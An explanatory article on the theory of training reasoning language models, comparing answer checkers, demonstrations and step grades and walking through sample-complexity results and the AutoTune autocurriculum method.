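# Cheap answer checking and costly step-by-step supervision in training reasoning models

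## What kinds of feedback can a reasoning model learn from?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. It produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time, and each new token depends on the problem, called the *prompt*, and on everything the model has written so far. The text from the first step to the answer is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The intermediate steps help the model reach correct answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters on school arithmetic. It solved 20.6% of problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when it gave the answer alone.

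Developers improve a model's reasoning by training it further on feedback. A teacher can write solutions for the model to imitate, someone can grade the steps the model writes itself, or a program can check only the final answer. These kinds of feedback differ greatly in cost and in how much information they carry.

### One problem, four kinds of feedback

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 problems like this one. Beth bakes four batches of cookies, two dozen to a batch, and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? Its written solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

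Suppose a model in training gets this problem wrong by writing 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 8 × 10 = 80 cookies, then 80 ÷ 16 = 5.

A *demonstration* is a correct trace from a human or machine teacher, such as the three steps that end in 6. It shows the model what to write at every point, including the multiplication by 12 that the model missed. A *step grade* judges one step of the model's own trace. Here the grader would pass the first step and fail the second, which shows where the mistake is but not how to fix it. An *answer label* is the correct final answer, here 6, without the steps that lead to it. An *answer checker* marks the model's answer of 5 as wrong and gives no other information.

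Labels and checkers are both forms of *outcome supervision* because they apply only to the final answer. Both can therefore miss errors in the steps. A model that mistakenly multiplied by 10 and then made a second error in the division could still reach the correct answer, 6, and its trace would count as a success under either.

The word "verifier" has two meanings in this literature. Theorists often call an answer checker an "outcome verifier", meaning a fixed procedure such as a comparison with a stored number. The "verifiers" in the title of Cobbe and colleagues' paper are trained models that estimate how likely a solution is to be correct. Most later work calls such a model a *reward model*, and it can make errors that a comparison of two integers cannot.

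### Two meanings of process supervision

Researchers call feedback on the reasoning itself *process supervision*, and have used the term for both demonstrations and step grades. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) included both. Its process-based methods used the human-written solutions in GSM8K as training data, and also used human marks on steps that the researchers' own model had written. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the term only for step grades. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step of model-written solutions to harder mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They collected about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a reward model.

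The narrower sense also suits the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) define process supervision as a reward after every step and outcome supervision as a single total reward for the whole trace. The learner can read the full trace in both cases, but *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that outcome supervision doesn't mark whether a given step was correct.

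Demonstrations and step grades provide different information. A demonstration of T tokens gives the learner T examples of the right next token, but all of them follow the teacher's path, so it contains no information about other methods the learner might have tried. A step grade applies to the learner's own path, but a failing grade rules out only one of many possible continuations. Lightman and colleagues point out that when a solution is entirely correct, outcome and process supervision both indicate that every step is correct, so step grades may add nothing. This assumes that a right answer implies right reasoning. For a wrong solution, step grades also show where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues chose to leave out the steps after it. Uesato and colleagues instead counted every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so the division 80 ÷ 16 = 5 above would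 fail although the arithmetic is sound.

Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators the reference solution next to the model's attempt, so each problem they graded already had a demonstration attached. Spotting an error takes less work than writing a solution, but in this study the step grades added to that work instead of replacing it.

The main theoretical result, from *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is that an answer checker can exponentially reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Much of the experimental literature instead compares answer checks with step grades. So an experiment in which step grades beat answer checks does not contradict the theorem, and the theorem gives no reason to think that step grades are unnecessary.

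### Why a rejection says less than an answer

Anyone who has the label for a problem, say 6, can check a proposed answer by comparing it with the label. Finding the label with only a checker is harder, because it can take many guesses. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) notes that after a wrong guess, the learner knows only that this particular answer is not the right one. That is enough to identify the right answer when there are two possible answers, but when there are a thousand, it leaves 999 candidates.

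Learning theorists call this situation *bandit feedback*. In the standard version, the learner gets a new example each round, makes one guess, and learns only whether it was right. With K possible answers, a uniformly random guess is right with probability 1/K, so the learner uncovers a label about once every K rounds. This gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed that is K times the bound for learning from labels. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the full factor is not always necessary. Its method first learns to narrow the K possible answers to about K/2, then guesses only within that shorter list to halve it again, and continues until one answer remains. The total number of examples needed depends on how many answers the set of candidate models leaves open on each example, which can be far fewer than K. For some sets, though,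 a factor of order K is unavoidable.

Learning from checks instead of labels hurts a reasoning model less than the worst case suggests, because the model does not guess at random. If it already solves half of its prompts, half of its checks confirm a correct answer and so tell it as much as a label would. It also has its own trace leading to each accepted answer, which a label would not provide. In the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, the learner may submit several answers to the same prompt, so it need not wait for a similar problem. The disadvantage matters mainly on prompts where the model is weak, since a long run of rejections may teach it almost nothing.

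Answers can also be checked on tasks that have more than one correct answer. For example, many different programs compute the Fibonacci numbers, and any that gives the right outputs will pass the test cases. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that his team had planned to call their training method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but chose "verifiable" rewards because some tasks have a test but no unique answer.

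For mathematics problems, the checker usually compares the model's answer with a stored label. If the label is 6, the developer has that number, but the model is told only whether its answer is correct. The two kinds of feedback therefore differ in whether the model receives the label itself or only a verdict, and a developer who has paid for labels can still use them only for checking.

### Two ways to train

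*Supervised fine-tuning* is training by imitation. The developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to each token of a set of demonstrations, given the tokens before it. On the cookie problem, the model becomes more likely to write "8 dozen" after reading the question, then more likely to write "96" after "8 × 12", and so on. A set of n demonstrations, each T tokens long, gives the model nT next-token predictions to learn from. When a stronger model writes the demonstrations, people often call the procedure distillation.

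In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model learns from its own answers, without demonstrations. Lambert describes a cycle of sampling several answers to each of several questions and shifting the model towards the correct ones, often reusing the same questions. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which added RLVR as a final stage after fine-tuning on demonstrations and on preferences between pairs of model-written responses.

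*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained one of its models with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which adds up to about 5.3 million traces over 10,400 steps. A rule compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the program against test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, encouraged the required format. The laboratory did not constrain the reasoning itself. The update compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group of 16, so a question on which every attempt earns the same reward contributes nothing to the update. The basic weakness of learning from a checker alone is that it can only select among things the model already sometimes writes.

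### The formal setting

Determining how much feedback is enough requires a precise model of the task. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) supplied one that Rajaraman and colleagues build on. In this model, a next-token rule reads a string and outputs one token. It first reads the prompt, then repeatedly reads the prompt followed by all the tokens it has output so far, stopping after T rounds. The last token is the answer, and the earlier output tokens are the reasoning.

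T is the trace length. Real traces vary in length, but one can pad the short ones, so fixing T loses little generality. In GSM8K a solution has between two and eight steps, while DeepSeek allowed its model up to 32,768 tokens per attempt and later doubled that limit. The rule stays the same in every round, just as a language model uses the same parameters for every token, so the learner has only one rule to find, however long the trace.

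Rajaraman and colleagues then assume the following:

- Prompts x come independently from a fixed distribution ρ, and the trained model will face prompts from the same distribution.
- The learner has a class Π of candidate models, and at least one model in Π, written π\*, answers every prompt correctly.
- A checker V takes a prompt and a proposed answer, and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
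- A teacher, asked about a prompt, returns a trace written by π\*.

The goal is a model whose answer ŷ(x) satisfies

Pr[ V(x, ŷ(x)) = 1 ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over prompts from ρ and over any randomness in the model. The number ε is the *target error*, the share of prompts on which the trained model may still answer wrongly. With ε = 0.01 the learner must get 99 prompts in 100 right. Because an unlucky sample of training prompts could mislead any method, the guarantee only has to hold with probability 1 − δ for some small δ. Only the final answer counts towards success, even for a learner that trained on full traces.

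These are strong assumptions. No real class of models is known to contain a perfect one, and real checkers make mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of the problems in GSM8K contained serious errors, even after extensive quality control.

The *class complexity* d measures how rich the class Π of candidate rules is, and so how hard it is to learn. For a finite class, d can be the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, d = 10, because ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. For infinite classes with only two possible tokens, theorists use the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The *Natarajan dimension* extends this to larger vocabularies. It is the largest d for which there are d inputs, each with two different candidate outputs, such that for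 every way of choosing one of the two at each input, some model in the class produces exactly the chosen outputs. It never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of models.

For example, the class of all tables that assign one of K answers to each of d separate questions contains K^d tables, and its Natarajan dimension is d whether K is 2 or a million. The number of labelled examples a learner needs follows this dimension closely, up to a factor logarithmic in K. But *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* shows that, for this class, the number of checks needed is larger by a factor of order K with K possible answers than with two. So d is a good guide to how many labels or demonstrations a learner needs, but a poor guide to how much it can learn from rejections.

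### What the learner pays for

"How much data does it take?" has at least four answers in this setting, and papers do not all report the same one.

| Quantity | One unit |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One problem from the distribution, with no solution attached |
| Checks | One verdict on one proposed answer |
| Demonstrations | One complete trace from the teacher |
| Generated traces | One trace written by the starting model or by any later version of the learner |

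In ordinary supervised fine-tuning every prompt comes with a demonstration, so the first and third rows are equal. They can differ once the learner can choose which prompts the teacher solves. Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 prompts once and fails on 150. If the teacher then solves only those 150, training uses 1,000 prompts, 1,000 generated traces, 1,000 checks and 150 demonstrations. An RLVR run that makes 16 attempts at each prompt uses the same 1,000 prompts with 16,000 traces, 16,000 checks and no demonstrations. Which approach costs less depends on the relative prices of traces, checks and demonstrations. For learning without a teacher, Rajaraman and colleagues treat trace generation as the main use of resources, because it takes up most of the computing time in practice.

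*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the paper above, measures supervision in a different unit. The learner can ask the teacher for a single intermediate state of a computation, and each request counts as one unit. A full trace then counts as T units instead of one, so bounds from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Checking an answer tends to take little work because a machine can do it. The answers in GSM8K are integers, so an exact string match is enough. In other mathematics tasks, the developer asks the model to put its final answer in a box, and a few lines of code extract it and compare it with the correct one. For programs, the developer runs unit tests, which are short scripts that call the code on known inputs and check the outputs. Someone has to write the test or work out the answer once, but that work does not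 grow with the number of attempts. Even when a person does the checking, confirming a proposed answer is usually quicker than finding the right one. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of judging whether a picture shows a horse, which is easier than choosing the right category from a long list.

Demonstrations take a lot of work because someone has to solve each new prompt and write down the solution. A human teacher must understand the task, and a machine teacher must already be good at it, so machine teachers don't help a laboratory whose own model is the best available. *DeepSeek-R1* identifies dependence on human-annotated traces as an obstacle to scaling. Step grades present much the same difficulty. Lightman and colleagues knew of no simple way to automate them and relied on people, and Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their annotations because annotators disagreed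 too often or the problem was ambiguous.

This cost difference applies only to tasks with checkable answers. When a model is asked to explain opportunity cost to a student, a script has no single correct answer to compare with the response. Lightman and colleagues expected easy checks to become rarer as tasks grow more complex.

Where answers are easy to check, the theory's central problem is how to reach a target error ε with as few demonstrations from a teacher as possible. The learner has a large supply of prompts and can use the checker almost without limit. This resembles *active learning*, an older branch of machine learning in which the learner picks which examples an expert should label. An active learner has to use its own uncertainty to work out where it is likely to be wrong, whereas here the checker identifies errors directly, prompt by prompt, before the learner requests any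 demonstrations.

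## How many examples does a learner need from demonstrations alone, or from answers alone?

A learner without an answer checker works from a fixed set of examples, each a random prompt with either a demonstration or an answer label. It looks for a next-token rule that fits them all. Joshi and colleagues analysed both cases for the setting above, in which one rule generates all T tokens of the trace. Given demonstrations, their learner returns any rule in the class that reproduces every trace exactly. Given answer labels, it returns any rule in the class whose last token matches the label on every example, regardless of the tokens before it.

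### Finite classes

Suppose first that the class Π is finite. A rule that answers more than a share ε of prompts wrongly fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |Π| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole training set is at most |Π|e^(−εm). This falls to δ when

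m = (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,024 candidate rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 993 examples. Joshi and colleagues state the bound with an extra factor of 2. The bound is the same for demonstrations and answer labels. It does not depend on the trace length T, because running each of the 1,024 rules for T steps produces at most 1,024 different ways of answering.

Demonstrations seem to have no advantage when the formula uses ln|Π|, which is a crude measure of a class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the formula gives more than a trillion examples at ε = 0.01. The VC dimension can be much smaller, and when it replaces ln|Π|, the number of examples needed differs between demonstrations and answers.

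### Where the trace length comes in

For a class of VC dimension d with two possible tokens, Joshi and colleagues proved that about d·log T/ε demonstrations or about d·T/ε answer labels are enough, where T is the number of tokens in a trace and ε is the allowed error rate. Both bounds also have a factor of log(1/ε) and a small term for δ, the allowed probability of failure. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, log₂ T is about 10, so the second bound is about a hundred times the first.

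The difference arises because demonstrations show the learner the intermediate steps of the trace, while answers alone do not. As in supervised fine-tuning, m demonstrations of length T give the learner mT next-token examples. A rule that predicts every one of these tokens correctly will also reproduce the full traces on its own, because each correct token extends its output exactly as the teacher's trace continues, so its next prediction is also correct.

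Longer traces don't require many more demonstrations, because two effects roughly cancel. A single wrong token can spoil the answer, so a rule may need a per-token error near one in 100,000 to get 99% of 1,000-token traces entirely right. But each demonstration of that length also supplies 1,000 tokens to learn from.

The proof makes this precise with Sauer's lemma, which states that a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (ek/d)^d different patterns of outputs on k inputs. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns. With demonstrations, k is mT, so this logarithm grows only logarithmically with T. With answer labels, the learner doesn't know which intermediate tokens led to the answer, and each prompt has up to 2^T possible continuations. k is then m·2^T, so the logarithm grows linearly with T.

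This count of continuations is loose, but for some classes even a better proof could not remove the T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a small example. Each rule in the class has its own infinite string of bits. If the text so far is the beginning of that string, the rule writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. The class has VC dimension 1.

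Take a string that opens with T zeros, and use as prompts one zero, two zeros and so on up to T zeros. For T = 3, the string is 000 followed by three unknown bits b₁, b₂, b₃:

| Prompt | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, b₁ | b₁ |
| 00 | 0, b₁, b₂ | b₂ |
| 000 | b₁, b₂, b₃ | b₃ |

The three answers can take any combination of values, so knowing two of them doesn't help predict the third. A learner that sees only answer labels must therefore see nearly every prompt, but a single demonstration on the prompt 000 contains all three bits.

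Suppose T is 1,000 and we draw 99 of the 1,000 prompts at random. Their labels give at most 99 bits, and a learner that guesses the labels of the other prompts is wrong on about 45% of new prompts. The demonstration for the longest prompt drawn gives the answers to all shorter prompts, and on average about 1% of the prompts are longer.

Joshi and colleagues had already proved a version for every d and T. In each case, there is a class of VC dimension d on which any learner given fewer than dT/2 answer labels is wrong on at least a quarter of prompts, with probability at least 0.8. They also point out that the number of examples needed depends heavily on using the same rule at every step. In an earlier framework by Malach, each step has its own rule, and the number of examples grows in proportion to T even with full demonstrations.

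### When answers are enough in principle but not in practice

A learner with enough examples must still find a rule that fits them. Joshi and colleagues study a class for which this is the only difficulty. A *linear threshold* rule multiplies each of the last d bits by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and writes 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. On strings of d bits there are at most 2^(d²) different rules, up to a constant factor in the exponent. By the finite-class formula, about d²/ε answer labels are therefore enough, however long the trace is.

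Demonstrations make the weights easy to find. If the last three bits are 1, 0, 1 and the next token is 1, then the first weight plus the third plus the constant must be at least zero. Every token of every trace gives one such inequality, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time (growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). With answer labels alone, the learner doesn't know which bits determined the last token. Those bits depend on the weights the learner is trying to find, so it can't write down the inequalities.

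Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class from answer labels, even to an error a fixed amount below one half. They assumed that circuits made of threshold units, with a fixed number of layers, are hard to learn, which follows from standard cryptographic assumptions such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. For any such circuit, they constructed a single threshold rule that computes the circuit's output when run for enough steps. An algorithm that efficiently learned the rule from its answers would therefore also efficiently learn the circuit.

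The hardness result also applies to learning with an answer checker. A learner that has the labels can check answers itself by comparing them with the labels, so replacing the labels with a checker cannot make the problem easier. Joshi and colleagues call this computational gap "perhaps the biggest advantage of Chain-of-Thought training". However, the result is a worst-case one about learning from scratch, and it doesn't cover a learner that starts from a model that already writes some correct traces, as reinforcement learning does in practice.

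Demonstrations can make very general classes learnable too. Joshi and colleagues constructed a class of next-token rules that can imitate any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with a given number of internal states. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the number of states, which corresponds to the program's length, and hardly at all on how long the program runs. Training on demonstrations takes time polynomial in the program's running time. A learner therefore needs few demonstrations of a short program that runs for a million steps, although each demonstration is very long.

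### How much of the dependence on length is real?

The 2025 bounds left open whether learning from demonstrations requires the log T factor, and whether the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone can grow at a rate between logarithmic and linear.

Hanneke and colleagues removed T from the bound for demonstrations in April 2026. They used *sample compression*, in which the learner picks a few training examples from which a fixed procedure can rebuild a rule that fits all the others. A rule that depends on few examples and still fits the rest is unlikely to do so by luck. They split each demonstration into its T next-token examples and applied a known compression method based on a majority vote. The difficult part was making sure that each rule in the vote depends on only a few whole demonstrations. Their bound avoids T but has an extra factor called the dual VC dimension. This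 is about as large as d for many natural classes but can be as large as 2^(d+1).

Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed that factor as well. With two tokens, the number of demonstrations needed is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

which is the same as for learning to predict a single token. No method can improve on this in general, because a trace of length one is a single-token problem. For larger vocabularies, the same formula holds with a different measure of class complexity, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension. So as far as the number of demonstrations goes, a long trace is no harder to learn than one token.

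Li's learner is far from practical because, for every new prompt, it builds a graph of all the traces that the class could produce on the training prompts and the new one together. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, later reached the same rate for two tokens with a much simpler method. *Bagging* means training several models on random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote. Here each model must reproduce every trace in its own resample, and the vote chooses each token in turn. The method uses log₂(2T/δ) models, rounded up, which is 21 for δ = 0.05 and traces of 32,768 tokens, the limit DeepSeek first used.

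The vote matters because a single rule that fits all the demonstrations can do worse. Li constructed a case in which the error of such a rule grows with log T, because the rule has to be right at every step. Altabaa and colleagues show that on most new prompts, most of the resampled models are right at any given step. The models that fail at step 40 may not be the ones that fail at step 900, but the majority is right at both steps.

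Running 21 models takes 21 times as much compute per token. To avoid this, a single model can learn from traces the ensemble generates for new prompts. With n demonstrations of T tokens each, this takes about n·ln(nT) extra prompts without solutions, or roughly 14,000 for 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each.

"Optimal" here refers only to the rate of growth. The constant in the bagging proof is above 87,000, so the theorem is not a practical guide to how many demonstrations to buy. The complexity d is also hard to determine for a real model, although according to Altabaa and colleagues, *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) gives tight bounds on the VC dimension of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

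Hanneke and colleagues found that the number of answer labels needed can grow with T at nearly any rate between constant and linear. They took the class of bit strings above and allowed free bits only at chosen positions. If these positions are each one more than a square number (1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on), then no stretch of 100 positions contains more than ten free bits, and the number of labels grows like the square root of T. Other spacings give other rates. They also proved that no single dimension of a class can both determine whether growth is slower than linear and bound its rate. So for a new class, there may be no shortcut to working out how the number of labels grows with T.

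### Learning one prompt at a time

The results so far assume that training prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) drops this assumption. An adversary picks the prompts one by one, and the learner answers each before seeing the correct trace or the correct answer. The paper studies how many mistakes the learner makes in total.

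The *Littlestone dimension* L of the class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner predicts single tokens. A learner that sees the full trace after each round makes at most L mistakes, however long the traces are. It keeps a list of all rules that fit everything so far and predicts the trace that would leave the list with the highest Littlestone dimension. At most one trace can leave the list's dimension unchanged, so each wrong prediction lowers it by at least one, which can happen only L times.

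When the learner sees only answers, the number of mistakes can grow with the logarithm of the trace length, and again almost every slower rate occurs for some class. This is much slower than the linear growth for random samples, but only because finite Littlestone dimension is a stronger condition than finite VC dimension. For example, the class of rules that output 1 for every real number above some threshold has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

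Linear thresholds are an exception to the general advantage of traces. Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that the best possible number of mistakes on them is of order d², whether the learner gets traces or only answers. Traces still help computationally, because a polynomial-time learner that gets them makes at most about d²·log d mistakes, while under the same assumption about circuits as before, no polynomial-time learner can keep its mistakes to a polynomial number from answers alone.

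### How much does a trace add to its answer?

All these bounds are for the worst class of a given complexity, so they don't determine how much a trace helps on a particular task. That depends on how much the trace reveals about the method behind it, which can be almost everything or very little.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, proposed a way to measure the difference. Take a rule that gets more than a share ε of the answers wrong, and let q be the probability that on a random prompt it nevertheless writes the same trace and the same answer as the teacher. It survives m demonstrations with probability q^m. The *CoT information* I(ε) is the value of −ln q for the bad rule that is hardest to tell apart from the teacher. For a finite class, the number of demonstrations needed is then at most

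(ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε),

which is the earlier formula with I(ε) in place of ε.

Suppose every rule that gets more than 1% of answers wrong also writes a different trace on at least half of all prompts. Then I(ε) is at least ln 2, or 0.69, and a demonstration is worth about 69 answer labels. I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so when the class contains the teacher's rule, seeing the traces can't increase the number of examples needed. That number stays the same if the traces have nothing to do with how the answers are produced, and falls to one if each trace spells out the whole rule.

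Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure in simulations on two small classes. The first was finite automata, machines that read a string symbol by symbol, move between a few states, and accept or reject the string according to the state they end in. The trace is the list of states visited. For strings of ten symbols, the predicted gain over answer labels was about 600 times, and the simulated learners needed between 100 and 1,000 times fewer examples. Most of the gain remained when learners saw only the first part of each trace. For the second class, a version of the linear thresholds with a window of 8 bits and 16 steps, the predicted gain was about 6 times and the simulated gain was about 5.

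The gap between 600 and 6 on two toy problems suggests that no single ratio between demonstrations and labels holds in general. The researchers could compute I(ε) because they could list every candidate rule, which nobody can do for a language model.

The guarantee that traces never hurt also depends on the learner's class of rules containing the teacher's rule. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that can match all the teacher's answers but none of its traces. Every rule in that class gets every trace wrong, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest wrong traces has no basis for choosing. It would do better to ignore the traces and train on the answers. A small model could have a similar problem when it imitates a much stronger teacher or a human who skips steps.

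### Models that sample their tokens

The rules so far always produce the same token after the same text, but language models usually sample each token from a distribution. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026), each rule assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a demonstration is one random trace of many the teacher could have written. A candidate that gave the observed token a low probability becomes less plausible but isn't ruled out, as a deterministic candidate would be after one mismatch with the teacher.

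Rajaraman and colleagues give a bound for ordinary supervised fine-tuning in this case, as a corollary of earlier work. It is of order

log(|Π|/δ) · log(1/ε) / ε²

demonstrations, again with no dependence on T. At ε = 0.01, the factor 1/ε² is 10,000, where the deterministic bounds have 100. This is an upper bound, and it does not establish that randomness makes so many demonstrations necessary.

With answers alone, randomness can be far more damaging. Doron-Arad and colleagues constructed a class of just two stochastic rules that a learner can tell apart almost at once from single tokens. A learner that sees only the last token of a trace of length T can make on the order of 2^T avoidable errors over about 4^T rounds. This matches the scale of a simpler problem, in which two coins whose chances of heads differ by 2^(−T) take on the order of 4^T flips to tell apart. When the rules are deterministic,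 a class of two is about the easiest to learn, with or without traces.

### The cost that remains

Demonstrations thus make the number of examples needed independent of trace length, and often make the computation feasible, but the number still includes a factor of 1/ε. In the deterministic case, Rajaraman and colleagues use a baseline of about d/ε demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, for a teacher who solves every prompt in a random sample.

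A standard argument shows why no learner can avoid this in general. Suppose d equally rare prompts together make up a share 4ε of the distribution, and the rules in the class can answer them in any combination. Until the learner has seen half of these prompts, it can only guess on the rest, which make up at least 2ε of the distribution. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the error is at least ε. Only a share 4ε of random prompts is rare, so collecting d/2 rare ones takes about d/(8ε) demonstrations. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,250 demonstrations, of which about 50 are useful.

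Traces don't help here, because the trace on one rare prompt may give no information about the next one. The class of bit strings has a milder form of the same problem. A rule that is wrong only on the longest 1% of prompts produces a different trace only on those prompts, so its CoT information is also about 0.01.

Each further gain in accuracy takes more demonstrations than the last. Reaching 99.9% accuracy takes about ten times as many demonstrations as reaching 99%. At 99%, the model gets only one new prompt in a hundred wrong, and a teacher who can't tell which one must write demonstrations for all hundred.

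## How does an answer checker cut the number of demonstrations exponentially?

If a model gets one prompt in a hundred wrong, an answer checker can find that prompt, so the teacher doesn't have to solve the other 99. In the example with 100 rare prompts, a learner without a checker needed about 1,250 demonstrations to reach 99% accuracy. A learner with a checker can attempt each prompt first and ask for a demonstration only when the checker rejects its answer. If it already answers the common prompts correctly, it needs at most 100 demonstrations, one per rare prompt, at any target error. It still has to draw more than a thousand random prompts to see 50 of the rare ones, but most of the prompts it draws need only a check.

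This case is easy because a demonstration for one rare prompt doesn't affect the others. Usually, training on a new demonstration also changes a model's answers to other prompts, and may make correct answers wrong. Two methods deal with this problem. Halving is simple but far too slow for large classes of models. AutoTune, the method of Rajaraman and colleagues, needs only ordinary training runs.

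### Halving the list of candidates

For example, a class Π might contain 2^20 models (about a million), one of which answers every prompt correctly. The learner draws a random prompt, runs every model on it, and submits the most common answer to the checker. This is a *plurality vote*, so the winning answer doesn't need a majority. If the checker accepts, the learner moves on to the next prompt. If the checker rejects, the learner gets a demonstration from the teacher and removes every model whose answer differs from the teacher's.

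Each demonstration removes at least half of the remaining models. The rejected answer had at least as many votes as the correct one, so at most half of the models gave the correct answer, and only those stay. The perfect model always stays, so after 20 demonstrations it is the only one left. In general, log₂|Π| demonstrations are enough, whatever the target error ε.

The number of checks does depend on ε. Suppose the learner wants an error of at most 1%, with a 5% chance of failure. It can stop once the current vote gets 605 random prompts right in a row. A vote wrong on more than 1% of prompts passes that test with probability at most 0.99^605, or about 0.0023. There are at most 21 different votes, one before the first demonstration and one after each of the 20, so the total chance of stopping too early is below 5%. The learner makes at most 21 × 605 checks, or about 12,700.

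Without a checker, the bound of Joshi and colleagues gives about 3,400 demonstrations for the same class, error and failure probability, or half that without their extra factor of 2. At ε = 0.001, the 3,400 rises to about 34,000. With the checker, the number of demonstrations stays at 20, while the number of checks rises to about 127,000.

When there are only two possible answers, the learner can infer the right one when the checker rejects the other, so it doesn't need the 20 demonstrations. With more than two, it needs the teacher, but halving uses only the last token of each demonstration, so 20 answer labels would work just as well.

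The method requires too much computation to be practical. With a million candidate models and 12,700 checks, the learner has to generate about 13 billion traces to take its votes. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the list of candidates would be too long to write down.

Infinite classes are a lesser problem. *Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) replaces the class with a finite list such that every model in the class agrees with some listed model on all but a share ε of prompts. For a class of complexity d, the number of halvings is then of order d·log(1/ε). The list may not contain a perfect model, so the learner can't remove a model for a single mistake. Instead, it looks for mistakes of the plurality vote in N small random samples. If it finds one in more than a third of the samples, it removes the models that are wrong on more than N/9 of the mistakes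 it found. But it still has to keep the whole list and vote over it.

### How AutoTune works

AutoTune is short for Autocurriculum Fine-Tuning. An *autocurriculum* is training in which the model's own successes and failures decide which prompts it trains on next. Where halving starts with every candidate and removes the bad ones, AutoTune starts with nothing and trains a few dozen models one after another. It works as follows:

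1. The learner decides on a number of models k, which grows with log(1/ε), and splits its prompts into k equal batches.
2. Before training a new model, it runs all the earlier models on the prompts of the next batch. The checker marks their answers, and the learner counts how many of the models solved each prompt.
3. It keeps each prompt with a probability that depends on this count, and discards the others. It stops once it has enough prompts to train a model to an error of 1/4.
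4. The teacher writes demonstrations for the prompts it kept, and the learner trains the new model on them by supervised fine-tuning.
5. After k rounds, the learner answers new prompts by a plurality vote of the k models.

In each round, the new model only has to be right on three quarters of the prompts that the filter selects, so the number of demonstrations it needs is proportional to d and doesn't depend on the final target ε.

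The filter does the difficult part. The weight of a prompt is the chance that the next model's vote on it will decide the final result, supposing that each later model solves it independently with probability 3/4. (The paper's main text describes the weight as the chance that the final vote succeeds, but its formula gives the chance of a decisive vote.) Dividing by the largest weight in the round gives the probability of keeping the prompt. With five models in all, far too few in practice, the probabilities are:

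| Earlier models that solved the prompt | Second model | Third model | Fourth model | Fifth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | – | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0 |

When the learner trains its third model, it keeps every prompt that both earlier models failed and one in nine of those that both solved. Later, it drops prompts once the majority vote of the five models is decided. A prompt that three models have solved already has its majority, and a prompt that the first three models all failed can get at most two correct votes. For the fifth model, only the prompts with two correct votes out of four matter.

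So AutoTune uses some demonstrations on prompts that most of its models can already solve, and it abandons some of the hardest prompts.

This scheme comes from *boosting*, a branch of learning theory that grew out of Kearns and Valiant's question of whether many models that are only slightly better than guessing can be combined into one that is nearly perfect. Robert Schapire, one of the creators of AutoTune, proved in 1989 that they can. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, gave a more efficient method and showed that it combines the fewest models possible. AutoTune takes its filter and weights from Freund's work.

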